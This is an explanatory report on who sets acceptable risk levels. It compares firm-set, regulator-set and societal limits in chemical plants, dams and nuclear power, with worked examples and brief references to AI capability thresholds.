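# Who sets the acceptable level of risk: firms, regulators and societal targets in chemical plants, dams, medicines and AI

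## What a risk tolerance is and who can set it

A risk tolerance is the likelihood and severity of harm that a decision-maker is prepared to accept. Every hazardous industry has one, even if nobody has written it down. A company that stores chlorine, a dam owner, a drug maker and an AI developer all stop adding safeguards at some point, and somebody has accepted the risk that remains. In some industries the firm itself chooses that point, while in others a regulator does, or a public body sets one number for every operator.

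The same risk can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on who sets the limit. In a hypothetical case, a chlorine tank at the edge of a village gives the nearest resident a 1 in 50,000 chance each year of dying from a leak. Its owner requires engineers to keep that chance below 1 in 10,000, so the tank passes. A regulator who judges each site separately might order the company to fit an extra valve, costing $6,000 a year, because it would cut the risk by 40 percent. In a country whose government allows no plant to impose a risk above 1 in 100,000 on any neighbour, the tank would be illegal even with the valve.

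### How engineers express risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. An accident that kills ten people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year causes an average of 0.001 deaths a year, as does an accident that kills one person and has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Many people do not see these two risks as equal, so safety engineers distinguish two further measures.

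Individual risk is the yearly chance that the hazard kills one person in a given position. Suppose the tank leaks once in 1,000 years, the wind blows towards the nearest house a tenth of the time, and the gas kills one in five of the people in its path. Multiplying the three gives the 1 in 50,000 above. Building more houses nearby does not change that figure, but it raises the societal risk, which is the yearly chance of accidents that kill many people at once. A leak while the wind blows towards the houses has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. It would kill about ten people if 50 were in the path of the gas, and about a hundred if 500 were.

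Engineers usually draw societal risk as an F-N curve, a graph of the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. The table gives an example for a larger plant, also hypothetical, that could have three different accidents, and compares its curve with two possible limits.

| Deaths (N) | Yearly frequency of this accident | F, yearly frequency of N or more deaths | Limit of 0.01/N | Limit of 0.01/N² |
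|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00111 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.00011 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |

Each accident contributes the same 0.001 deaths a year on average. Under the first limit, the plant passes at every number of deaths, by at least a factor of nine. Under the second limit, it narrowly fails at ten deaths and fails by a factor of ten at a hundred. Whoever picks the slope of the line decides how much worse to consider one accident with a hundred deaths than a hundred accidents with one death each.

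Under ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", the operator must keep reducing risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The valve on the chlorine tank would prevent 0.0004 deaths a year, a benefit of $4,000 a year if preventing a death is worth $10 million. If the valve cost $6,000 a year, an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it, but ALARP would require it because the cost is not grossly more than the benefit. ALARP would not require a containment building costing $200,000 a year. Somebody has to decide where "grossly" begins. Regulators can combine the principle with fixed numbers. Koessler and colleagues report that in the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million, which leaves a wide range open to argument.

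That argument usually takes the form of a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the tank, the argument might be that the pump overfills it once in ten years and the alarm and automatic cut-off each fail one time in ten, so a leak is expected once in 1,000 years. Test records would support each of the three figures.

### Three arrangements and four jobs

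A firm-set limit is a risk tolerance that the company creating the hazard chooses and can change. American chemical companies largely set their own limits. Federal agencies require them to assess their hazards but impose no universal numerical limit on risk, according to Southern California Edison, PG&E, SoCalGas and SDG&E's *Joint Survey Report Regarding Risk Tolerance Approaches* (2026), and a committee inside the company typically oversees its risk criteria. AI companies do something similar when they write capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before stronger safeguards apply.

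With a regulator-set limit, a public authority fixes the tolerance, either by rule or case by case. An American aviation rule says that the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator leans towards case-by-case judgment and reviews a safety case for each facility. The resulting risk reduction can differ between facilities, according to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*.

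A societal target is a level of acceptable risk that a public body sets on the public's behalf for every operator of a given kind. For example, under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals, a reactor should add no more than 0.1 percent to Americans' existing risk of death from other accidents. If those accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, the limit for the reactor is one in 2 million a year. This limit is based on the risk to people living near the plant, whereas the aviation rule starts from the machine. In practice a regulator has to apply a societal target, so such targets overlap with limits that regulators set themselves. A published target also need not be binding. The California utilities describe the American reactor figures as goals in a policy statement, which an operator can miss without breaking a rule, while Behrens and Özcan present related limits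 on reactor failure as ones operators must show they meet.

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define thresholds, but encourage AI companies to experiment with their own in the meantime. However, even a regulator with the right to set a limit may give in to pressure to relax it.

Managing a risk limit involves up to four jobs. Someone chooses the limit, someone estimates the risk, someone may check the estimate, and someone has the power to change the limit or exempt a plant from it. In nuclear power, the authority typically chooses and checks while the operator estimates. A firm left to itself may do all four. Loosening, meaning a rise in the risk actually accepted, can happen in any of these jobs. The chlorine tank example shows how, with the written limit staying at 1 in 100,000 throughout.

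Whoever sets the limit also decides what it covers. If a limit of 1 in 100,000 applies to each tank rather than to the whole site, an owner with ten tanks can lawfully expose the same resident to a total risk of 1 in 10,000.

A company has even more room to adjust the risk estimate. If an engineer changes the alarm's assumed failure rate from one in ten to one in a hundred, the tank's estimated risk drops from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500,000, which meets the limit. If the company has bought a better alarm, the risk has fallen, but if it has only changed the number, it is accepting a risk that the limit forbids. Koessler and colleagues list this problem among the arguments against risk thresholds, noting that thresholds may create an incentive to produce artificially low estimates.

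Checking can weaken even when the risk limit and the estimated risk stay the same. If inspectors stop asking for test records and maintenance gets worse, an alarm assumed to fail one time in ten might fail one time in two, making the real risk five times the estimate. A person with authority to change the limit may instead grant a one-year waiver and renew it four times. Weaker checking and repeated waivers may leave very little record, whereas an open revision of the limit leaves one that outsiders can find.

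### What California's utilities found

California is now trying to decide who should set the risk tolerance for its power lines and gas pipes. After a gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno in 2010, the state's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates private energy companies, built up a formal method for weighing their safety spending, but it never adopted an explicit tolerance. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Phase 4 Decision* (2025) defines risk tolerance as the most residual risk that ratepayers would find acceptable, given the cost of reducing it further. The commissioners acknowledged that no such figure exists. The safety work that utilities propose implies a tolerance, but nobody states it, and it does not reflect what ratepayers want. In effect, the firms set an unwritten limit within a budget that the regulator approves. Commission staff had suggested letting the utilities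 determine interim tolerances, but the Commission deferred the question and ordered the companies to find out how other industries handle it.

The order directed the companies to find out whether a regulator sets the baseline risk tolerance in other industries and, if it doesn't or does so only partly, how firms set, implement and modify their own. It named nine industries: aviation, chemicals, mining, oil and gas, nuclear power, autonomous vehicles, spaceflight, investor-owned utilities elsewhere, and the large California utilities themselves. The companies added dams. They had 80 days and produced a literature review, though it is usually called a survey. They first circulated it in November 2025, according to the Mussey Grade Road Alliance (2026), a residents' group concerned with wildfire, and formally filed it on July 31, 2026.

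Southern California Edison, PG&E, SoCalGas and SDG&E conclude that regulators often set a baseline and companies then refine it, but their industry chapters support a weaker claim. They found that the regulator sets the tolerance for nuclear power and dams, does not set it for American oil and gas, and "partially" sets it for everything else. "Partially" includes chemicals, where British authorities use explicit numbers and American ones mostly do not. It also includes aviation, where the utilities found that regulators require airlines to run a safety management system but prescribe no fixed threshold. The one-in-a-billion figure for aircraft failures applies to how manufacturers design aircraft, not to how airlines operate, so there is no single answer to who sets the limit in aviation.

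Chapter after chapter of the review also describes companies updating their tolerances in light of incidents, new technology and audits, but almost never states whether the tolerances became looser or stricter. Every industry chapter except the one on spaceflight repeats, nearly word for word, the claim that the industry prefers to manage catastrophic risks proactively, so it is hard to treat the claim as a separate finding about each industry. In August 2026 an administrative law judge at the Commission, in a *Ruling Directing Filing of Additional Information Within 10 Days* (2026), asked the companies to provide any notes they had made on the literature they cited and to state whether they had applied any of the approaches in their own safety filings.

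The review comes from people with a stake in the answer, and unusually, their interest favors more spending on safety. Customers pay for a utility's safety work, and capital spending enlarges the asset base on which the utility earns its profit. The Utility Reform Network (2026), a consumer group, therefore argues that the companies want a tolerance as close to zero as they can get, and the Mussey Grade Road Alliance agrees. The review's conclusion fits that interest. It supports spending more by stressing that regulators in comparable industries look beyond average losses and take special care over catastrophes. This does not make the conclusion false, and the consumer group has its own interest in low bills. The group also concedes that incentives can change once the Commission has fixed a budget, because the utility should then want to do the approved work as efficiently as possible.

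A chemical company or an AI developer is in nearly the opposite position, because it pays for its own safeguards and has rivals who may spend less. So the California review is useful for showing who does which job, but it offers little evidence about how competition affects a risk limit. In its *Assigned Commissioner's Scoping Memo and Ruling* (2026), the Commission leaves open whether to adopt a standard that utilities must meet or a more flexible framework, and aims for a proposed decision in the last quarter of 2027.

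### What would show that a limit holds

A risk limit that has stayed the same for twenty years is weak evidence that the limit holds in practice, because the risk actually accepted can change while the number stays the same. Cases are more informative when a firm stood to gain from more risk, somebody had the power to allow it, and the risk actually accepted did not change. It helps a great deal to compare similar firms under different arrangements, or the same firms before and after a change in who sets or checks the limit. A refusal that cost money, such as keeping a plant shut or delaying a product launch, is stronger evidence than a policy document.

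Accident counts seldom show how a change in risk tolerance or safety management has affected safety. A hundred plants, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a major accident per year, would together average one such accident a century. If a looser tolerance made every plant ten times as dangerous, they would average one a decade, but there would still be a 37 percent chance of no accidents in a given decade. Where accidents are frequent enough to count, it is still hard to tell why their number changed. The California utilities cite a fall in American aviation accidents from 0.126 per million flight hours in 2004–2008 to 0.033 in 2019–2023, and credit safety management systems. They give no comparison group, so better aircraft or better training could account for some or all of the fall.

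Several kinds of evidence are therefore needed. Written limits and their revisions show open changes, but not changes made within the estimates. Economic theory can identify who has a reason to loosen standards and under what conditions, but not how often they do. Statistical studies can compare many firms facing more or less competition, provided the researchers can separate the effect of competition from other differences between markets. In controlled tests, researchers vary who makes an estimate, or who pays for it, while holding the hazard fixed. Accident investigations show waivers, skipped checks and convenient assumptions in the most detail, but only where something went wrong.

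## Chemical plants: the same hazard under three kinds of limit

Companies run much the same chemical processes in countries that limit risk in very different ways. American agencies require a plant to analyze its hazards but let the company decide what level of risk is acceptable. The British regulator publishes limits, then argues with each company about how far below them its risk should be. Dutch law sets a numerical limit, which is mapped around the plant. All three approaches require someone to estimate how often accidents will happen, and a common method of estimating this shows what a company must do to meet a limit and how easily a poor estimate can make that limit ineffective.

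### From a limit to a piece of equipment

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) estimates how often one fault will lead to one bad outcome. Engineers estimate how often the fault occurs, then multiply by the probability that each safeguard fails. Suppose the cooling on a chemical reactor fails once every five years, or 0.2 times a year. An alarm sounds, but one time in ten the operator does not stop the reaction. The vessel then bursts, with a one in ten chance of killing someone. Multiplying 0.2 by 0.1 and 0.1 gives 0.002 deaths a year, or an average of one death every 500 years.

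If the company accepts a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a death from a fault like this, it has to cut the risk by a factor of 20, or by a factor of 200 if it accepts only 1 in 100,000. Engineers often do this with an automatic shutdown system, which they rate by safety integrity level. A level 1 system cuts the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, a level 2 system by 100 to 1,000, and a level 3 system by 1,000 to 10,000. The looser limit therefore requires a level 1 system and the stricter one a level 2 system, which often needs duplicate sensors and valves and more testing.

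The engineers can also close part of the gap on paper by taking credit for one more alarm. The alarm itself fails one time in ten, so the estimate drops to 0.0002 deaths a year. Meeting the stricter limit then requires only a twentyfold cut, so a level 1 system is enough, as it was under the looser limit.

This is legitimate if the new alarm works independently of the first, but two alarms that summon the same operator are not independent. Suppose half the failures of the first alarm happen because the operator has left the control room. The second alarm is useless on those occasions, so it roughly halves the risk instead of cutting it tenfold. With the level 1 system in place, the true risk would be about 1 in 20,000 a year, five times the company's limit, even though the plant would comply on paper.

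The international standard for shutdown systems makes each company responsible for its own risk criteria. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) reports that similar British sites with similar hazards use targets "sometimes orders of magnitude apart", with little explanation. Some companies aim for a risk so low that the regulator would normally ask for nothing more, while others accept a much higher risk. Consultants wrote the paper from their own casework, so it shows that targets can differ this much but not how common the extremes are.

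The consultants propose targets of their own, which differ by a factor of ten between old and new plants:

| Accident | Yearly frequency, existing site | Yearly frequency, new site |
|---|---|---|
| One death | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Two deaths | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Ten deaths | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |

Each of these targets assumes something about the rest of the site. Stanley and colleagues divide a tolerable total risk by ten, assuming that a site has about ten possible accidents of similar size. At a site with forty, every analysis could meet its target while the total risk was four times what the company meant to accept.

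The comparison with a target also depends on whether engineers count the risk to one person or the risk that anyone dies. If six shift operators share the danger from the reactor equally, the 0.002 deaths a year become an annual risk of about 1 in 3,000 for each of them. An engineer who compares that smaller figure with a target for the death of anyone at all understates the risk sixfold. The consultants describe confusing the two measures as a common mistake, but not all the mistakes favor the company. Some had led to demands for a level 3 system against a minor accident, and others had cancelled out. Much of the variation may therefore come from confusion rather than pressure to save money, and analysts often disagree about estimates anyway.

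### The United States: rules without a number

Two federal rules govern American plants that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA) process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, dates from 1992 and protects workers. It requires companies to analyze how their processes could fail and what the consequences would be, act on the findings, and update the analysis at least every five years. The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Risk Management Program protects people and the environment outside the plant, and requires companies to estimate how far a worst-case release would reach.

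Neither rule sets a general limit on risk, so an inspector can cite a plant for a missing analysis or an ignored recommendation but has no number for judging whether the remaining risk is too high. The OSHA rule had been in force for over a decade when an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005. Under Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, companies likewise commit to good management rather than to a particular level of risk.

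The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry-supported body within the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), explains how companies can choose numerical limits on risk in its book *Guidelines for Developing Quantitative Safety Risk Criteria* (2009). Jones and Frank (2009) introduced the book to the industry in *Choosing Appropriate Quantitative Safety Risk Criteria*, noting that some companies based their criteria on British or Dutch limits while others had "home grown" ones. *Ensuring Consistency of Corporate Risk Criteria*, another AIChE paper, reports that the book recommends anchoring company criteria to existing government ones, so an American plant may use a Dutch limit that does not appear in American law.

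When a firm borrows a government's number for its own limit, the limit becomes somewhat harder to loosen, because managers have to explain why they are departing from a recognized standard. They are not obliged to keep it, though, and *Understanding and Developing Quantitative Risk Criteria* lists criteria that are "too lax" among the pitfalls for companies writing their own. Not every company has a number. According to *Process Safety and Chemical Security* (2010), most large, global chemical companies had defined criteria by then, but that claim doesn't cover smaller companies. In the pipeline industry, Southern California Edison, PG&E, SoCalGas and SDG&E cite a 2016 study in which nearly half of the operators surveyed had defined a level of risk they would not tolerate.

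One reason for leaving the number unwritten is legal. A company that writes down 1 in 10,000 has recorded that it accepts some chance of killing someone, and after an accident a lawyer can read that out to a jury. AIChE advertises its book partly as a way to reduce such liability, since a company can point to an industry guideline. That gives companies a reason to stay near the guideline, which would restrain one firm that wanted to take more risk than its rivals but would do little if the whole industry began to accept more risk.

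### Four revisions of the EPA rule

Federal rules can also loosen, and the Risk Management Program has changed direction repeatedly since 2017. In January 2017 the EPA added requirements on accident prevention, emergency response and public information. It then paused key provisions, and most never took effect, according to its *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026). In *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2019), the agency repealed or weakened several of the new requirements, arguing that it would do better to improve the performance of a subset of plants. A 2024 rule restored many of them.

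The 2024 rule required plants in sectors with high accident rates to evaluate safer technologies and chemicals and to install reliable safeguards, according to AIHA (2026), an association of occupational health specialists. Plants that had reported accidents had to investigate the root causes and hire an outside auditor. The rule also gave employees a larger part in safety decisions and people living nearby more access to information. It mainly strengthened the checks on each company's work, which matter because the rule still set no limit on risk and left each company to choose the limit and estimate the risk.

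Several states and industry groups challenged the rule in court. *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, a commentary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, reports that the court granted a government motion in March 2025 and that the EPA announced the next day that it would reconsider the rule. The EPA's formal proposal, issued in February 2026, would drop the safer-technology requirements for existing refineries and chemical plants. It would also remove or scale back several other provisions, including those on third-party audits, employee participation and public information.

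The proposal was still not final in late September 2026, according to *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, a page by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes it. The 2024 rule therefore remained law, but it had changed less in practice than its text suggests, because plants have until May 10, 2027 to meet most of the new requirements and until May 10, 2028 to update the risk management plans they file with the EPA. If the agency finalizes the proposal before then, many of the 2024 requirements will be dropped before plants have to meet them, as the 2017 ones were.

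EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) argues that parts of the 2024 rule duplicate other requirements, fit poorly with OSHA's rule and burden plants even though no specific data show that they reduce accidents. The last argument is weaker than it looks, because requirements that never take effect cannot produce a record of accidents prevented. Evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as plants that adopted the same measures voluntarily or under state law.

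The cost argument is harder to dismiss. The proposal would save about $235 million to $242 million a year, according to the government's regulatory agenda, published by the Office of Management and Budget. Earthjustice counts 113 deaths and $6.74 billion in property damage at plants in the program since 2004, or roughly five deaths and $300 million a year. On those figures alone, the provisions would have to prevent a large share of the recorded harm for their benefits to match their costs. But the totals leave out some costs, such as lost production, and about 20,000 people also suffered injuries or sought medical treatment. Two decades of records also provide little evidence about the risk of a release that might kill hundreds of people once a century.

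The changes came after new presidents took office, and according to the agenda entry, the 2024 rule and the new proposal stem from executive orders issued by successive administrations. Industry groups pressed for loosening through petitions and lawsuits, so competition may have contributed, but its effect can't be separated from that of party politics on the available record. The EPA at least has to loosen its rule in public, with a written justification and a period for objections, whereas a company can move its own target from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 in a committee meeting.

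### Britain: limits that rarely bite

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, set out its limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). HSE considers a yearly risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose the risk. Below 1 in a million, it considers the risk broadly acceptable for both groups. HSE calls these figures guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks, and they cover only risks of death.

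The limit for workers comes from an earlier HSE document on nuclear power stations, which suggested it as the highest risk that any substantial group of workers should face for a large part of their working lives. HSE judged that the limit for the public should be ten times lower. It says it chose these limits with the hardest activities to control in mind, and that they reflect international agreements. The 1 in a million figure is based on a comparison with everyday risks. Averaged over a lifetime, people face a risk of death of roughly 1 in 100 a year from all causes, and they readily accept about 1 in a million a year from electricity, which also saves many lives.

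HSE says that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 the yearly death rate was 1 in 12,984 in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying, and 1 in 21,438 in construction. Even the highest of these rates was about a thirteenth of the limit for workers. A small group can be in much greater danger than the average suggests, but a typical employer in these industries could have let its risk rise tenfold without reaching the limit.

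Most of the pressure to reduce risk therefore has to come from the ALARP duty. An operator must first follow recognized good practice, whatever its risk estimate. Beyond that, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, reduces the duty to asking what more the operator could do to cut the risk and why it has not done so. The operator must adopt any measure that looks reasonable to an engineer unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

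The guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices. Just above the broadly acceptable level of risk, a company might have to spend up to that amount per death prevented. At higher risks, that amount is multiplied by a factor that rises with the risk. According to the guidance, 10 was a suggested maximum, or £16.5 million per death prevented, but nobody had settled how the factor should rise from 1 to 10.

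On these figures, the first improvement to the reactor is worth far more than the second. Cutting the risk from 0.002 deaths a year to 1 in 10,000 prevents 0.0019 deaths a year, which justifies spending about £31,000 a year at the maximum multiplier. Cutting it further, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, prevents 0.00009 deaths a year and justifies about £1,500 a year. If a level 2 shutdown system costs £5,000 a year more than a level 1 system, the company can decline it on these grounds, unless good practice requires it or including the value of avoiding a wrecked reactor changes the result.

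The most hazardous sites must set out this reasoning in a safety report, and a team of the regulator's inspectors decides whether the operator has made its case. According to Stanley and colleagues, a site that uses its own criteria usually has to show that they are at least as strict as HSE's. That rules out the loosest targets, but the consultants still found wide variation under this system. Even with a published limit on total risk, each company decides how much of that total a single fault may contribute.

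### Fifty deaths at Canvey Island

For a major industrial site, HSE proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people would be intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeded 1 in 5,000 a year. This limit goes back to studies of the refineries and chemical stores on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. After Parliament had discussed the studies and the companies had made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. HSE based its criterion on that judgment, so the limit was roughly the risk of an existing site that the government had decided not to close. HSE warned that the criterion might not suit other hazards, such as a burst dam.

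This limit has also had less force than the ones for individuals. According to the inspectors' guidance, HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risk. Companies were to make cheap improvements voluntarily and might make larger ones as old equipment wore out. Stanley and colleagues point out that the region above the line, which HSE had called "intolerable" in 2001, became "uncomfortably high" in the 2012 guidance. The number stayed the same, but they suspect the new wording reflected the policy of not enforcing it. In their experience, though, the industry treats the two terms as equivalent.

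British companies had a competitive reason to prefer a weak societal limit. In 2007 HSE consulted on whether to take societal risk into account at major sites, and a large majority of respondents said it should. The chemical industry objected that overly strict criteria could disadvantage British businesses in the world market. By 2018, according to the consultants, the government still had not decided how to do so. The objection may have contributed to the delay, but the difficulty of measuring and dividing up societal risk may have been enough to cause it.

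HSE is much stricter about new houses than about existing plants. It advises local planning authorities against most significant housing developments where a resident's risk would exceed 10 in a million a year, and does not object below 1 in a million. The chlorine tank in the earlier example exposed its nearest neighbor to a risk of 1 in 50,000, or 20 in a million. It could go on operating beside an existing house as long as its owner met the ALARP duty, but HSE would advise against building a new estate where that house stands. HSE makes this distinction because refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs relatively little compared with rebuilding a plant.

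### The Netherlands: a line on the map

Dutch law limits the risk at each location around a chemical plant. Analysts calculate the yearly chance that a person who stood at a given spot all year, without protection, would die in an accident at the plant. They then draw a contour through the points where that chance is 1 in a million. Homes, schools and hospitals may not stand inside it, so a municipality cannot allow new houses there, and the plant cannot expand if that would move the contour over existing houses. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* (2009) notes that the Dutch criteria applied to existing situations as well as new ones, while the British planning criteria concerned new development near an existing plant.

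Compliance depends on where the line falls, so the Dutch government also prescribes how to calculate the line, including which software to use. Companies therefore have less room to choose a method that suits them, although the calculation still depends on information about the plant.

For accidents with many victims, the Dutch used a guide value of 0.001 divided by N² per year, where N is the number of deaths. This allowed an accident with ten or more deaths once in 100,000 years and one with a hundred or more once in 10 million years. At 50 deaths, the limit was 1 in 2.5 million a year, 500 times stricter than the British figure of 1 in 5,000.

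The reactor example shows how widely the limits on risk to individuals differ. If the person in danger is a neighbor who is always at home and faces no other industrial hazard, that person's risk is 0.002 a year, or 1 in 500.

| Limit | Who sets it | Highest yearly risk | Reduction needed | Shutdown system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser company target | The company | 1 in 10,000 | 20-fold | Level 1 |
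| Stricter company target | The company | 1 in 100,000 | 200-fold | Level 2 |
| British limit for the public | HSE | 1 in 10,000 | 20-fold, then more if reasonably practicable | Level 1 or higher |
| Dutch limit for homes | National law | 1 in a million | 2,000-fold | Level 3 |

Ale (2005) compared the British and Dutch systems in *Tolerable or Acceptable* and was surprised to find very similar land use and levels of risk, although the table suggests that people living near chemical plants would be far safer in the Netherlands. He stresses that the two countries' criteria come from different legal and political histories, and that the same number need not mean the same thing in both.

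The British planning advice helps explain some of the similarity in results. Its thresholds of 1 and 10 in a million are close to the Dutch contour, and both systems protect people mainly by keeping new houses away from plants. The British upper limit of 1 in 10,000 looks lax beside the Dutch number, but it is only a backstop, and most operators stay well below it because of ALARP. Part of the gap in the table therefore comes from comparing this backstop with a limit that Dutch planners use every day. The similar results still do not prove that the two approaches work equally well. Both countries are rich and densely populated, and both were subject to the same European rules on major accidents at the time. Any of these factors could have made their results similar.

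The Dutch contour is still a legal limit, but the societal value has lost legal force over the years. Government policy in the 1980s treated both as maximums. A 2004 decree wrote the contour into law, but by then the societal value was only a guide value, which a municipality could exceed if it justified its decision. The Environment and Planning Act, in force since January 1, 2024, keeps the 1 in a million limit for homes. National rules under the act replace the guide value with "attention areas" around a plant, where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people even indoors. Municipalities must take the danger to groups into account in these areas, and can do so by keeping buildings out or requiring extra protection.

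Whether this counts as loosening depends on what municipalities do. The areas draw attention to severe accidents even when they are very unlikely, and building a fire-resistant wall may save more people than calculating the risk. But a town that wants to build apartments near a plant no longer has to explain why it is exceeding a national number. The pressure on this limit also has a different source than in Britain, where the chemical industry worried about foreign competitors. In the Netherlands, much of the gain from a weaker societal limit goes to towns and developers who want the land.

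## Dams and nuclear reactors: numerical targets adopted for the public

Dams and nuclear reactors seldom fail, but one failure can kill hundreds or thousands of people nearby. American agencies have published numerical targets for how low that risk should be. The dam agencies mostly apply their targets to dams they own, while the nuclear regulator applies its targets to the companies that run reactors.

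### From the largest flood to a yearly probability

For most of the twentieth century, engineers judged a dam by the worst conditions it could survive and didn't have to estimate how likely it was to fail. A common standard was the probable maximum flood, the largest flood that specialists consider reasonably possible at a site. A dam that couldn't pass this flood needed a bigger spillway, the channel that carries excess water past a dam.

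The standard did not cover failures unrelated to floods. The US Bureau of Reclamation's Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976 while its reservoir was filling for the first time, killing 11 people. According to the Bureau's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022), the designers had replaced some of the fractured rock under the dam with soil so that they could inject less grout, which put easily eroded material directly against open cracks.

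Congress passed a dam safety act two years later, and the Bureau of Reclamation began using numerical risk analysis in the mid-1990s. According to its *Guidelines for Achieving Public Protection in Dam Safety Decisionmaking* (2003), another reason for the change is that enlarging a spillway to handle the probable maximum flood may increase the danger from smaller floods. Even the strictest design standard leaves some chance of failure.

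Engineers now list the ways a dam could fail and split each into steps, much as they do for a chemical plant. Suppose a reservoir has a 1 in 10 chance each year of reaching a critical level. If it does, water seeping through the foundation has a 1 in 100 chance of starting to carry soil away. The chance that nothing stops the erosion naturally is 1 in 2, and the chance that emergency work then fails is 1 in 10. Multiplying the four gives a yearly failure probability of 1 in 20,000. Specialists calculate the chance of a flood or earthquake by published methods, but experts estimate the later steps mostly by judgment. They often start from even odds and adjust for what they know about the dam. Reclamation argues that an error of a factor of two or three should make little difference, because the numbers are only one part of each decision.

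Design standards are still used alongside the risk targets. Reclamation uses risk to decide which dams need work, then follows design standards when building the repairs. Its engineers may not cite a low risk estimate to leave out a standard feature just to save money. In contrast, a favorable estimate can allow a chemical company to install a cheaper shutdown system.

### Two tests for one dam

Reclamation applies two main tests to its 360 higher-hazard dams and dikes. The yearly chance of failure should be below 1 in 10,000, and the expected number of deaths should be below 0.001 a year. The second test is stricter than the first only if a dam's failure would kill more than ten people.

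The first number comes partly from the Bureau of Reclamation's record. When Teton Dam failed, the bureau's dams had operated for a total of about 10,300 dam-years, with one failure. The bureau's *Rationale Used to Develop Reclamation's Dam Safety Public Protection Guidelines* (2011) explains that the limit was meant to ensure a better record in future, and that British, Australian and Canadian bodies used the same figure for individual risk. The 2022 edition adds that about 0.9 percent of Americans died in 2019, which is 90 times the limit. This comparison makes the limit look somewhat stricter than it is for younger people, because most of those deaths were among old people. American children aged 5 to 14 die at a rate only slightly above the limit, a little more than 1 in 10,000 a year. However, most people in the path of a dam failure survive, so the risk to any one of them is usually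 well below the chance that the dam fails.

Suppose the dam with the seeping foundation would kill 200 people if it failed. It passes the first test, because its 1 in 20,000 chance of failing each year is half the permitted probability. It fails the second because it would cause an average of 0.01 deaths a year, ten times the limit. To reduce that average tenfold, Reclamation could rebuild the foundation to make the dam ten times less likely to fail, or install sensors and sirens that gave people time to leave, cutting the expected deaths in a failure from 200 to 20.

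| Hypothetical dam | Yearly chance of failure | Deaths if it fails | Expected deaths a year | First test (1 in 10,000) | Second test (0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 1 in 20,000 | 200 | 0.01 | Passes | Fails tenfold |
| With a warning system | 1 in 20,000 | 20 | 0.001 | Passes | At the guideline |
| With a new foundation | 1 in 200,000 | 200 | 0.001 | Passes | At the guideline |
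| A remote dam in poor condition | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | Fails tenfold | At the guideline |

The last three dams have the same expected deaths but are in very different states. The dam with the warning system is as likely to collapse as before, and the flood would destroy the same houses. The sirens and the new foundation are equally good by a measure that counts only deaths. This is partly right because a life saved by evacuation is worth as much as any other, and sirens usually cost far less than a foundation. But sirens save lives only if somebody notices the leak in time and people leave their homes, perhaps at night.

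It also depends on how well engineers can predict deaths. Reclamation's usual method uses the severity of the flood and the length of the warning to estimate the share of people who would die. It draws on roughly 60 past cases, none of which involved the rapid flooding of a very large city. An engineer can therefore make a dam pass the second test on paper by assuming a longer warning, just as one can make a chemical plant look safer by crediting an extra alarm.

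The first test limits how far this can go. The remote dam in the table would exceed its limit tenfold even if everyone downstream were certain to escape. Using both tests therefore protects people better than using either alone. Neither test covers an event like the 2017 spillway failure at Oroville Dam in California, where more than 180,000 people had to evacuate although the dam did not breach. Reclamation has since begun to assess such incidents separately.

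A dam can also start to fail the second test because more people move in downstream. If the population below the dam with the warning system grew tenfold, its risk would again be ten times the guideline. Reclamation doesn't control where people build, so when it repairs a dam it generally aims for a risk no more than a tenth of the guidelines.

### Who has to meet the dam limits

Reclamation's limits apply only to itself. One of its technical teams estimates the risk and proposes a decision, an internal advisory team reviews it, and the bureau's managers accept or reject it. The managers can leave a dam above the guidelines if there is a well-founded case against further action for now. Reclamation also says that in setting its numbers it makes no claim about what risk society should accept. This is similar to a firm setting its own limit, since the bureau chooses the number, estimates the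 risk and grants the exceptions itself, but the bureau has no competitors and spends public money.

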